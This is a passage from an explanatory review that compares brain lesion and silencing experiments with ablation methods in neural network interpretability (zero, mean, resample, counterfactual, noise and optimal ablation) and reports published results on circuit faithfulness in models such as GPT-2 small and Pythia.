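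Wurtz makes a stronger case for temporary inactivation, which in his view reveals the deficit before compensation can hide it. Bell and Bultitude agree that it best shows a region's immediate role, but they accept that it can also disturb other regions.

Another reply disputes some researchers' inference that a region was permissive if the animal recovers from its lesion. Slonina and colleagues argue that the brain is plastic enough for other circuits to take over from an instructive region too. Otchy and colleagues could largely exclude this because their animals recovered without practice, but researchers often can't make that argument. Quintana and colleagues cite mice that recovered a whisker task within about two days of losing the relevant cortex, but this recovery depended on experience, so either explanation could be right. Wolff and Ölveczky warn more generally that such experiments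 are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

### A reversible test

Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage experiment on primary visual cortex to decide between these explanations. They trained mice to lick a spout when a striped patch appeared on a screen, and measured how faint the patch could be before the mice missed it.

The lesion results had been ambiguous. Seven mice that lost this region on one side did much worse the next day and had recovered substantially but not fully by days 7 to 10. The lesion had also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that handles vision, which might have caused the remaining deficit.

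For the main experiment, the researchers used optogenetics to silence visual cortex. In separate recordings, brief light reduced the neurons' responses by 83%, and 40 minutes of continuous light reduced activity by 76%. Activity returned to normal afterwards. Thirteen mice then had six days of brief silencing, with the light on for about two seconds in a third of the trials. For the next six days the light stayed on throughout each session, which lasted about an hour. Finally, the researchers went back to brief silencing. The three stages should come out differently depending on what visual cortex does:

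| Role of visual cortex | Brief silencing | Continuous silencing | Brief silencing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only keeps another region excitable, and that region adjusts | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| It supplies the information, but the mice permanently switch to another source | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| It supplies the information whenever it is working, and the mice use another source only when it is not | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |

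Brief silencing made detection much worse. The mice did not clearly improve during half a session of continuous silencing on a transition day, but they recovered over the following days. The paper is inconsistent about how quickly: according to the text, the mice did about as well on the first full day of continuous silencing as they had without silencing, but according to a figure legend, they still did significantly worse. When brief silencing resumed, the deficit returned within half a session, and four days later it was about as large as it had been at first. Quintana and colleagues conclude that visual cortex is the mice's default source of information for this task, but that they can use another source if needed.

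During continuous silencing, the mice's hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. This is evidence against the possibility that another region adjusted to the silencing during each session, then lost the adjustment overnight because visual cortex worked normally between sessions. In that case, the mice should have started each day badly and improved as the session went on. This check could miss an adjustment that took only a few minutes, but an adjustment that fast should also have let the mice recover on the transition day.

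The method has two limits that did not affect this result. If the deficit had not returned, the researchers could not have told a permissive region from one that the mice had permanently stopped using, because the predicted outcome is the same in the table's first two rows. An hour of silencing a day may also be too short for some regions. HVC needed many hours to adjust to the loss of Nif, so performance might not recover in this design when a region like Nif is silenced, and the third stage would be uninformative.

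### From results to conclusions

If suddenly silencing a region causes a deficit, a researcher can claim that the behavior depends on the region's activity in that task and at that moment. To claim that the region supplies essential information, the researcher needs more evidence, such as a deficit that also persists after a lesion that spares the nerve fibers that pass through the region, or one that returns in the third stage of Quintana's test.

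Normal performance after a lesion shows that the rest of the brain can do the task without the region. The stronger claim that the region never contributed needs evidence that no other region took over, such as the first-day performance of Kawai's rats. Also removing the region most likely to have taken over is a useful check, though researchers may not know which region that is, as Sherrington's experiments on monkeys showed.

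## What does each kind of ablation put in place of the missing signal?

A researcher who ablates part of an artificial network chooses the exact values that replace the missing signal, whereas an experimenter who silences a brain region has little control over what the region's targets receive instead. Each common replacement keeps some of the original signal, destroys some, and may add something that wasn't in it.

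### The replacements as formulas

Let a(x) be a component's output on input x, and let M(x, r) be the model's output on x when the researcher replaces a(x) with r. An ordinary run is M(x, a(x)), or M(x) for short. The methods differ only in r:

| Ablation | Replacement r | What remains of a(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | μ, the average of a(x′) over all inputs x′ in a dataset D | The average output |
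| Resample | a(x′), for an input x′ picked at random from D | Only its usual range of values |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched version of x | Whatever x and π(x) have in common |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is random noise from a bell curve | Everything, but blurred |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest average loss on D | Nothing about the input, but any steady output that the model needs |

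*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output and δ(x) is the deviation from it on input x. Zero ablation removes both, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resample ablation keeps μ but replaces the deviation with one from another input. If zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, later layers probably depend on μ, like the MLP block in the earlier example that always received about 5.

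Zero would be a better choice if the network had been trained to treat it as "no signal". Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, does something like this. But Li and Janson point out that it also tends to make the network spread each computation over many components, which makes functions harder to locate. Retraining an existing model with dropout also produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

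### Ablating one direction

The same choices exist for a single direction. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along it, so that a(x)·v is the number that the researcher overwrites with r:

new output = a(x) − (a(x)·v)v + rv

Setting r to 0 gives zero ablation of the direction, and setting it to the average of a(x′)·v gives mean ablation.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this formula with r = 0 on the residual stream of an 80-layer model. The researchers removed the direction at every layer, because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. This cut the number of responses they classed as derailed from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of their data, and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other.

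Setting a direction to zero is as arbitrary as setting a whole head's output to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that nothing guarantees the resulting vector is meaningful to the model, and reports that zeroing a direction made one model produce nonsense. In one experiment, Li and Janson removed directions from the residual stream by subtracting only the deviation from the mean, which amounts to mean ablation.

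### Which average?

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the dataset used to compute the mean, because the mean keeps whatever the inputs in that dataset have in common. For example, a component's average over prompts for indirect object identification can still give later layers the information that the input is this kind of sentence. An average over general web text would remove that information too.

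Researchers differ in what they average over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages over 96 prompts for indirect object identification and over all token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes a separate average at each position, using corrupted prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses corrupted prompts from the task under study. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* averages over the language its models start from, so an ablated head keeps producing its typical output for that language.

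Averaging separately at each position can leak information when prompts differ in length. Few prompts reach the last positions, and if only one does, the average there is that prompt's own output. Li and Janson, who averaged by position over 20,000 prompts, avoided this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward.

For some tasks, a suitable dataset is hard to build. *Thinking Sparks!* studied open-ended math problems, which vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot test, mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit. The researchers decided that mean ablation could not distinguish the two groups and switched to zero ablation, which they describe as a test of what happens when the heads are turned off completely. That is a sensible reading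 of zero ablation, but the pilot doesn't prove that the averages were at fault, because the two groups may have mattered about equally.

### An average that the component never produces

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, looked at how often neurons take each value. Most neurons' values clustered symmetrically around zero, so zero and mean ablation had nearly the same effect on them. A minority had other distributions, including one neuron in the language model RoBERTa with two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a neuron can fall in the gap between its peaks. Pochinkov and colleagues propose peak ablation, which sorts the neuron's outputs into narrow bins and sets the neuron to the midpoint of the fullest bin.

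A toy network shows what can go wrong. Suppose a component outputs 8 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and the rest of the network computes the distance from 10:

output = |a − 10|

The output is always 2. Let the cost of an ablation be the squared difference between the new output and the normal one.

- Zero ablation gives |0 − 10| = 10, which is 8 too high, so it costs 64.
- Mean ablation writes 10 and gives an output of 0, so it costs 4.
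- Resample ablation writes 8 or 12. The output is 2 either way, so it costs 0.
- Optimal ablation writes 8 or 12 every time and also costs 0.

The network doesn't need information about which of its two values the component produced, so an ablation that measured only the effect of losing that information would show no drop in performance. Zero and mean ablation reduce performance here because they replace the component's output with values it never produces.

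Mean ablation does not always do less damage than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This may be because zero was a more common value for those units.

Averaging a component's outputs is different from averaging the effects of those outputs, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Hydra Effect*. If f stands for the rest of the network, mean ablation computes f(average of a), while resample ablation, repeated many times, computes the average of f(a). In the toy network, the first is |10 − 10| = 0 and the second is 2. The two are equal if f is linear, meaning that equal changes in a always produce equal changes in the output, but networks are mostly not linear.

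Replacing a layer's output with its output on another prompt takes more work, because a single replacement is weak evidence and the effects of several have to be averaged. McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, one at a time, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On average, this brought the layer's direct contribution to the predicted token close to zero, but the result varied substantially between replacements.

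### The case for resampling

The best-known argument against zero and mean ablation comes from *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network. The researcher takes the components that an explanation implies don't matter for a behavior, replaces their outputs with their outputs on other inputs, and checks whether the behavior persists. If a component doesn't matter, replacing one of its ordinary outputs with another should leave the behavior intact.

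*Causal scrubbing* objects that zero and mean ablation push the network off-distribution in an arbitrary way, as in the toy network. The effect on performance is also unpredictable, and can even be an improvement. Suppose a component doesn't matter for the data at hand, but the model happens to predict larger numbers when that component is set to its mean, a value that training never had reason to regulate. Mean ablation would then lead to two errors that resampling avoids. The component would look useful on inputs where the model tends to guess too high, because the guesses get worse, and harmful on inputs where it tends to guess too low, because they improve.

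The last objection is that a fixed value removes variation that the network relies on. *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with a three-module model trained with dropout. The model normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but if dropout silences M2, it switches to M3 and does almost as well. Zero-ablating M2 triggers the same switch, so M2 seems unimportant. Mean ablation does the same if M2's mean is zero. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on a different input, so the model still uses M2 but gets the wrong information, and performance drops.

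McGrath and colleagues also say that resampling is probably the most principled choice, because every value it inserts has occurred naturally. They add that the researcher can control what the replacement contains by choosing which inputs to draw from.

### A natural value in the wrong place

A value can be natural for the component and still clash with the rest of the network. Consider a second toy network, in which two components s and t both output the same random sign, +1 or −1, and the network multiplies them:

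output = s × t

Since s and t always agree, the output is always 1. Now the researcher ablates t.

Zero ablation gives an output of 0 and costs 1. The average of +1 and −1 is also 0, so mean ablation costs 1 as well. Any other constant c does worse. The output is then c half the time and −c the other half, so the average cost is

½(c − 1)² + ½(−c − 1)² = c² + 1

The average loss is smallest at c = 0, so optimal ablation also writes 0 and gives a loss of 1. Resample ablation writes a sign that matches s half the time. The loss is 0 when the signs match and 4 when they don't, because the output is then −1 instead of 1. The average loss is 2.

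Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation because it creates a state the network never enters, with s at +1 and t at −1 or the reverse. The same factor of two appears whenever the output is linear in the component and the score is squared error. If the network multiplies the component's output by w, mean ablation adds w² times the variance of that output to the squared error. Resampling adds twice as much because the original and the replacement both vary, and their variances add.

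*Causal scrubbing* recognizes a version of this problem. If researchers drew a separate input for every component they considered unimportant, the network would lose all the usual correlations between components. The paper holds that some of those correlations matter but leaves open which ones, so it lets the researcher decide which components share a replacement input and treats each choice as testing a slightly different explanation.

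### The constant that does least harm

Only optimal ablation gives the lowest loss in both toy networks, and Li and Janson prove that this is not a coincidence. They ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component, meaning with a replacement that carries no information about the current input. They call any method that meets this condition total ablation, which includes zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation.

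Their loss L is zero when the ablated model's predictions match the intact model's, and it grows as the two diverge. For a constant a, let

g(a) = average over x in D of L(M(x, a), M(x))

The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimizes g(a). An ablation's loss gap is the average loss it causes, so the loss gap of optimal ablation is g(a*).

No total ablation has a smaller loss gap than replacing the component's output with the constant a*. To see why, suppose a method replaces the output with A, which may be fixed, as in mean ablation, or random, as in resample ablation. A is independent of the input, so whenever A equals a particular value a, the average loss over the inputs is g(a). The method's average loss is therefore the average of g(A) over the values A takes, which can't be lower than g(a*), the smallest value of g.

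Comparing other total ablations with optimal ablation separates deletion from spoofing. Every total ablation deletes all the information that the component's output carried about the input, so if one has a larger gap than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. In the distance network, spoofing accounts for the entire gap under zero and mean ablation. In the sign network, losing t adds 1 to the gap, and the contradictory signs add another 1 under resampling.

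Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a model that adjusted sensibly would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the correct label a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. This state is in-distribution, because the model behaves exactly as it would on the other input.

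The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another, so changing almost any of them produces a combination that no input would. Many such combinations are harmless because later layers treat the new value like the old one. This is another reason they consider spoofing a more precise idea than being off-distribution.

### Finding the constant

There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. For attention heads, they restrict the search to values the head could write, so that the constant can't change parts of the residual stream that the head never reaches. If the search stops too early, the measured gap is larger than the true minimum.

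Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives an approximation that shows how the optimal constant relates to the mean. For a single unit,

a* ≈ (Σhᵢaᵢ − Σgᵢ) / Σhᵢ

where aᵢ is the unit's output on the i-th input, gᵢ is the slope of the loss at that output, and hᵢ is its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the output moves away. The result is a weighted average, in which sensitive inputs count for more, with a correction for the slope. If the slopes are zero and the curvature is the same for every input, it reduces to the ordinary mean. Li and Janson similarly show that the mean is optimal when the score is squared error and the rest of the network is linear in the component.

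The approximation uses the loss only near the component's normal outputs, so it can fail when those outputs are far apart. In the distance network, the loss has zero slope and the same curvature at 8 and at 12. The formula therefore gives 10, which is the worst constant between them. A search that starts from the mean would also start at 10.

### Matched inputs and added noise

Counterfactual ablation is a partial ablation, in Li and Janson's terms, because its replacement still depends on the input. One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", where the next two digits should be greater than 89. The matched prompt changes 1889 to 1801, so nearly every ending is acceptable. Since the rest of the sentence is the same, the replacement is unlikely to contradict what the other components have computed. But the replacement also gives the model the information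 the two prompts share, which may help it on the task.

The two prompts also have to line up token by token. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" don't, because the extra word shifts the rest of the sentence, so each later position would receive an output that belongs to a different word. The same problem affects resampling. Li and Janson found fairly low losses under resampling for the task with years, where all prompts follow one template, and fairly high losses for indirect object identification, where sentences differ in structure.

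A matched input can also carry the opposite answer instead of no answer. In the sign network, the sign can change only by reversing, so counterfactual ablation always makes s and t disagree. This raises the loss by 4, more than any other method here.

"Gaussian noise" refers to several procedures. The version in the table above adds noise to the component's output, so the original signal is still present. McGrath and colleagues describe a version that adds noise to the model's input and uses the output the component then produces. *Conditional Co-Ablation* discards the original output and draws a new one from a bell curve with the same mean and spread. This last version is a total ablation, but it matches the mean and spread of each number in the vector separately, so it may not preserve the usual relations between the numbers.

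Li and Janson compared added noise with optimal constants in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and corrupted the tokens that name the subject. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. This fell to 12.3% with noise three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, and to 8.7% with optimal constants in place of the subject. The difference suggests that the noise left some information about the subject intact.

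They then restored the normal last-token output of five attention layers at a time, a form of denoising, and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. With optimal constants, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while windows centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2%, and the same middle layers recovered 7.0%. The constants therefore showed more clearly which layers contribute.

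### Results on GPT-2 small

For the main comparison, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks on the indirect object identification task. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
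|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By the argument above, any damage beyond the optimal gap comes from spoofing rather than lost information. For the median component, spoofing therefore made up at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% from resampling and 67% from mean ablation.

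The last column compares how the methods rank the 156 components, with 1 meaning an identical order. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods when good matched prompts exist, and optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to it. This is encouraging for optimal ablation but not conclusive, because nobody knows the true ranking and counterfactual ablation inserts false names.

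For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap in the table is only about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap. Some components must therefore have a counterfactual gap many times larger than their optimal gap. The false names may be increasing the counterfactual gap for those components, or the fitted constants may be making up for their loss unusually well.

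Li and Janson also looked for circuits by keeping some of the model's 32,491 connections and ablating the rest. With 1,000 connections left, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The comparisons with mean ablation and resampling are weak evidence for the method, because constants chosen to minimize the loss should beat other total ablations.

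Li and Janson's comparison with hand-built circuits is more informative. For indirect object identification, the best circuit they found under optimal ablation had a loss 29% lower than a hand-built circuit of the same size. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one had losses 84% to 85% lower. If the hand-built circuit contains the important components, as they assume, spoofing by the ablated parts probably raised its loss under the other methods.

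### What a fitted constant can hide

Optimal ablation calls for caution mainly because it chooses its constant to keep the model working. Asiaee proves that fixing a unit at a constant c is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's bias. Optimal ablation therefore deletes the component and also repairs as much of the damage as a constant can.

Optimal ablation can miss a component whose steady output matters. If a head writes exactly 5 on every input, optimal ablation writes 5 too and finds a gap of zero, even if the model fails completely without that 5. The result correctly shows that the head carries no information about the input, but it doesn't show that the model can do without the head. Mean ablation would miss the head too. A purely permissive component, like Nif in an adult finch, could also score near zero. Running zero ablation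 as well helps detect such components. A large gap under zero ablation and a tiny one under optimal ablation indicate that later layers need some steady value from the component, but not information about the input.

The loss used to fit the constants also matters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits them to the correct answers instead of the intact model's predictions. The ablated model can then outperform the intact one, for instance if a constant happens to correct a systematic error. This can't happen under Li and Janson's loss, because no ablated model can match the intact model's predictions better than the intact model does.

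Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant might also bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for ablated ones even in a model trained without dropout, which weakens that argument.

In the three-module example from *Causal scrubbing*, M3 can replace M2 almost perfectly, so the model does nearly as well without M2, and optimal ablation correctly gives a small gap. But the intact model does use M2, and resampling detects this. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the goal is to remove M2 safely, which calls for optimal ablation, or to find where the computation normally happens, which calls for resampling.

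Two methods that break a network's weights into small parts use the opposite standard. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a part unimportant for an input only if ablating it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) enforces this partly by searching for the ablation amounts that do the most damage. In the distance network, shrinking the component's output from 12 to 0 increases the loss by 64, so the component would count as important by this standard. Optimal ablation gives it a score of zero, because one well-chosen value keeps the network's output at 2.

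## How much do the methods disagree on the same model?

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that replacing activations with zeros can damage an image network less than replacing them with their means. The comparison used an 11-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. The researchers ablated increasing numbers of its feature maps, each of which records where one pattern occurs in the image. Units in this network output zero whenever their input is negative. The researchers used zeros in all their other ablation experiments.

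The output of an attention head has no such floor at zero, and in language models the comparison often goes the other way. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts a model down to the parts that one task needs. This required keeping more components when the rest were replaced with zeros than with means. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studies how a model edits strings, reports that zeros and means gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

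### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and in whether they ablated at every token. Miller and colleagues then rescored published circuits under different choices.

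The circuit for indirect object identification originally scored 87% under mean ablation. Resampling gave systematically lower scores, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components. Ablating connections instead of components raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does. The score under mean ablation also rose with the number of prompts averaged. This makes sense because an average over one prompt is just a resampled output, so mean ablation with a small dataset falls between resampling and averaging over many prompts.

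The same study covers a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a language model, that recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. The original researchers had replaced everything outside the circuit with means. When Miller and colleagues resampled instead, accuracy fell to zero. A model that had only lost the information would still guess right a third of the time, since there are three sports in the test, but resampling inserts values from an athlete in another sport, which push the model toward that sport. The result doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact, not everything it needs to give the answer. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods.

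Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored circuits for two tasks under three replacements. One task is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The other, called docstring, requires a four-layer model without MLP blocks to supply the next argument name in a half-written description of a Python function. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated, and 1 means it favors the right answer as strongly as the full model. The table shows the two hand-built circuits and three of those found by automated searches.

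| Task and circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, hand-built | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, hand-built | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 connections) | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Both hand-built circuits look nearly complete under mean ablation and clearly incomplete under resampling. For the three automated circuits, resampling gives a score closer to 1 than mean ablation does. This may be because researchers had already used resampling to choose these circuits. ACDC normally decides which connections to drop by resampling them, and for the other two methods Zhang and colleagues picked the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 under resampling on separate prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because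 a smaller ACDC circuit for the docstring task scored 0.990 with means and 0.866 with resampling. Optimal ablation puts all five circuits fairly close to 1, as one might expect, since its constants are fitted to preserve the model's output.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. On prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, the hand-built circuit made the same choice 15% of the time under mean ablation, 10% under optimal ablation and 41% under resampling, even though resampling gave the circuit its worst overall score. This is partly because the circuit makes more mistakes of every kind under resampling. It also disagreed with the model on about 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, compared with 0.5% under mean ablation.

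### Removing a part or keeping it

The scores in the table come from keep-only tests, which can be far more sensitive to the replacement than removal tests are. These are the full results from *Through the Looking Glass* for both tests on the same components, in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small:

| Result | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the circuit changed the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
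| Keeping only the circuit preserved the prediction | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The paper attributes the high keep-only score under zero ablation to the components outside the circuit, many of which lower the predicted token's logit. For the median prediction in this model, the negative contributions total twenty times the net contribution in the token's favor. Zeroing the components outside the circuit removes their negative contributions, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

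Suppose a circuit adds 5 to the logit difference and the other components subtract 2 on every prompt, so the intact model scores 3. If a researcher keeps the circuit and zeroes everything else, the score rises to 5, or 167% of the original. If the researcher instead replaces the other components' outputs with their means or with resampled outputs, the −2 remains and the score stays at 3.

Suppose the researcher removes the circuit instead, and its output averages zero over the dataset because it favors each name equally often. Replacing its output with zero or the mean gives a logit difference of −2. Replacing it with the circuit's output from a prompt that has the opposite answer gives −5 − 2 = −7. The drop is twice as large under resampling (10 instead of 5), but the model picks the wrong name in all three cases, so a researcher who only counts changed predictions would find that the methods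 agree perfectly. This may partly explain the close agreement in the first row of the table.

The methods do disagree on finer measures when researchers remove components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by ablating them one at a time, and the ranking's score ranged from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. Li and Janson also found large differences between methods in the damage and the ranking when they ablated single components of this model.

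*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* reports another keep-only score that was probably inflated by zeroing the other heads. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers compared their circuit with a set of heads they labeled "near-zero". Keeping only the near-zero heads preserved the most accuracy in several languages, yet removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit.

Resampling tends to make a keep-only test harder to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their circuits small enough to read. The researchers tried requiring that performance not suffer when every part outside a circuit took any value it had produced on the training text. This requirement was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so they used mean ablation instead.

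A replacement that does damage of its own makes a component look more important when a researcher removes it, but makes a circuit look less complete when the researcher keeps the circuit and replaces the rest. Replacing the rest with zeros can also remove components that work against the circuit, which makes the circuit look more complete. These competing effects may explain why zeros raised the keep-only score in *Through the Looking Glass*, while *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* had to keep more components when it used zeros.

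### A specialization that came and went

The replacement can also affect whether two circuits seem to do different jobs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether language models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt was a series of random words followed by a repeat of its first few words, and the model had to predict the next word in the series. The researchers ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands and on a mixed set, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

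The circuits shared a core of connections, but each also had connections that appeared for only one band. If those connections were specialized, adding them to the core should help their own band more than the others. The table shows this advantage in percentage points of accuracy, calculated from the paper's average results:

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
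| Pythia 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resampling, nearly disappeared under zero ablation, and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. The researchers conclude that the specialization was a product of resampling.

The results only partly support that conclusion. Under zero ablation, the three largest models performed near chance, and the added connections raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so performance was too low for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger than under resampling but was not statistically significant. The core alone also performed close to zero under mean ablation, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

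Resampling, the method under which the circuits worked best, gives better evidence against specialization. In the largest model, the supposedly specialized connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Even if the 3-point difference is real, these connections help almost as much on the other bands as on their own.

### One head and one feature

A researcher reported a starker disagreement on an online forum. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, each ideally representing one thing. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responded to the second occurrence of a word. Zero-ablating one attention head in that layer reduced the feature's activity by 57%, and the researcher had half drafted a write-up naming this head as the feature's source. Mean-ablating the same head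 raised the activity by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activity by more than about 14%.

The researcher concluded that zero ablation had been misleading. That may be right, but mean ablation could also have hidden a real effect. The researcher computed the mean over test prompts that all contained a repetition, so it may have preserved some of the head's signal and with it the feature's activity. Using a mean over ordinary text would help check this, as would resampling, which the researcher did not try. The result also comes from a single layer of one model, and even there the methods sometimes agreed. Ablating another head reduced a different feature by about 30% with either zeros or means.

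### When the choice hardly matters

Zeros and means can also give nearly the same result. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* tested whether setting weights to zero had driven its findings by comparing zeros, in Gemma 3 1B, with the average of all the weights in the same matrix. The two lesions typically differed by only about 2% in how far they moved the model's next-token predictions from the intact model's. The contrast between damaging attention and damaging MLP blocks also looked similar under both methods, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same pattern.

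The methods agreed because the average weight was close to zero. Together, the replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. When each row or column of a matrix had its own average, the typical difference from zeroing rose to about 17% and 55%, and the similarity of the contrast fell to about 0.4.

This check provides little evidence about ablating outputs. A matrix filled with zeros and one filled with tiny numbers both produce almost no output, so both lesions remove the steady output that later layers may need. Comparing them can't show whether losing that output caused the symptoms.

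Agreement between two interventions is more informative when they could easily have disagreed. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia 410M prompts with 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. Switching the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. The researchers zeroed selected heads to see whether this shift disappeared. They also replaced the heads' outputs with their average from the opposite count to see whether that alone would reproduce it.

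When the Bs came first, a single head passed both tests. Zeroing it removed 91% of the shift, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layer. The replacement reproduced the shift to within about 3% of its full size. A head whose removal only disrupted the model could pass the first test but would be unlikely to pass the second. When the Cs came first, even 12 heads did less well. Zeroing them removed 66% of the shift, and the replacement gave a match of 76%.

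### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they did not have to interpret its weights. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input.

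Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Earlier researchers had tested three automated circuit-finding methods on this model and another compiled model. The methods used resampling or an approximation of it, but the researchers graded them against the circuits required under zero ablation, and none recovered those circuits perfectly. When Miller and colleagues applied all three methods to connections and graded them against the circuits required under resampling, each method recovered the circuits perfectly.

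The same reasoning applies to indirect object identification. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for studying how it picks the right name once the context calls for one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives a similar example from a programming task. Both prompts in each matched pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them entirely misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

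In the online discussion of Miller's paper, a reader argued that a sufficiently clear question has one correct ablation. Zeros, for example, are correct for asking what would reproduce a behavior from scratch. The reader considered mean ablation only a way to approximate the average result of many resamples with less compute. One author agreed that the question determines the method, but replied that mean ablation takes no less compute than a single resample and avoids pushing the model toward one particular wrong answer. The author also agreed with another reader that means over general web text should work as well as zeros for the first of the two questions about names.

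Both sides therefore want researchers to state the question before choosing a replacement. But differences in the question explain only some of the disagreements. In the compiled model, zeroing and resampling give correct answers to two different, sensible questions. In the sports experiment, the question was always whether the circuit could name the right sport without the rest of the model. Accuracy fell to zero because the replacement values pushed the model toward another sport, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

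## When does an unnatural internal state lead to a false conclusion?

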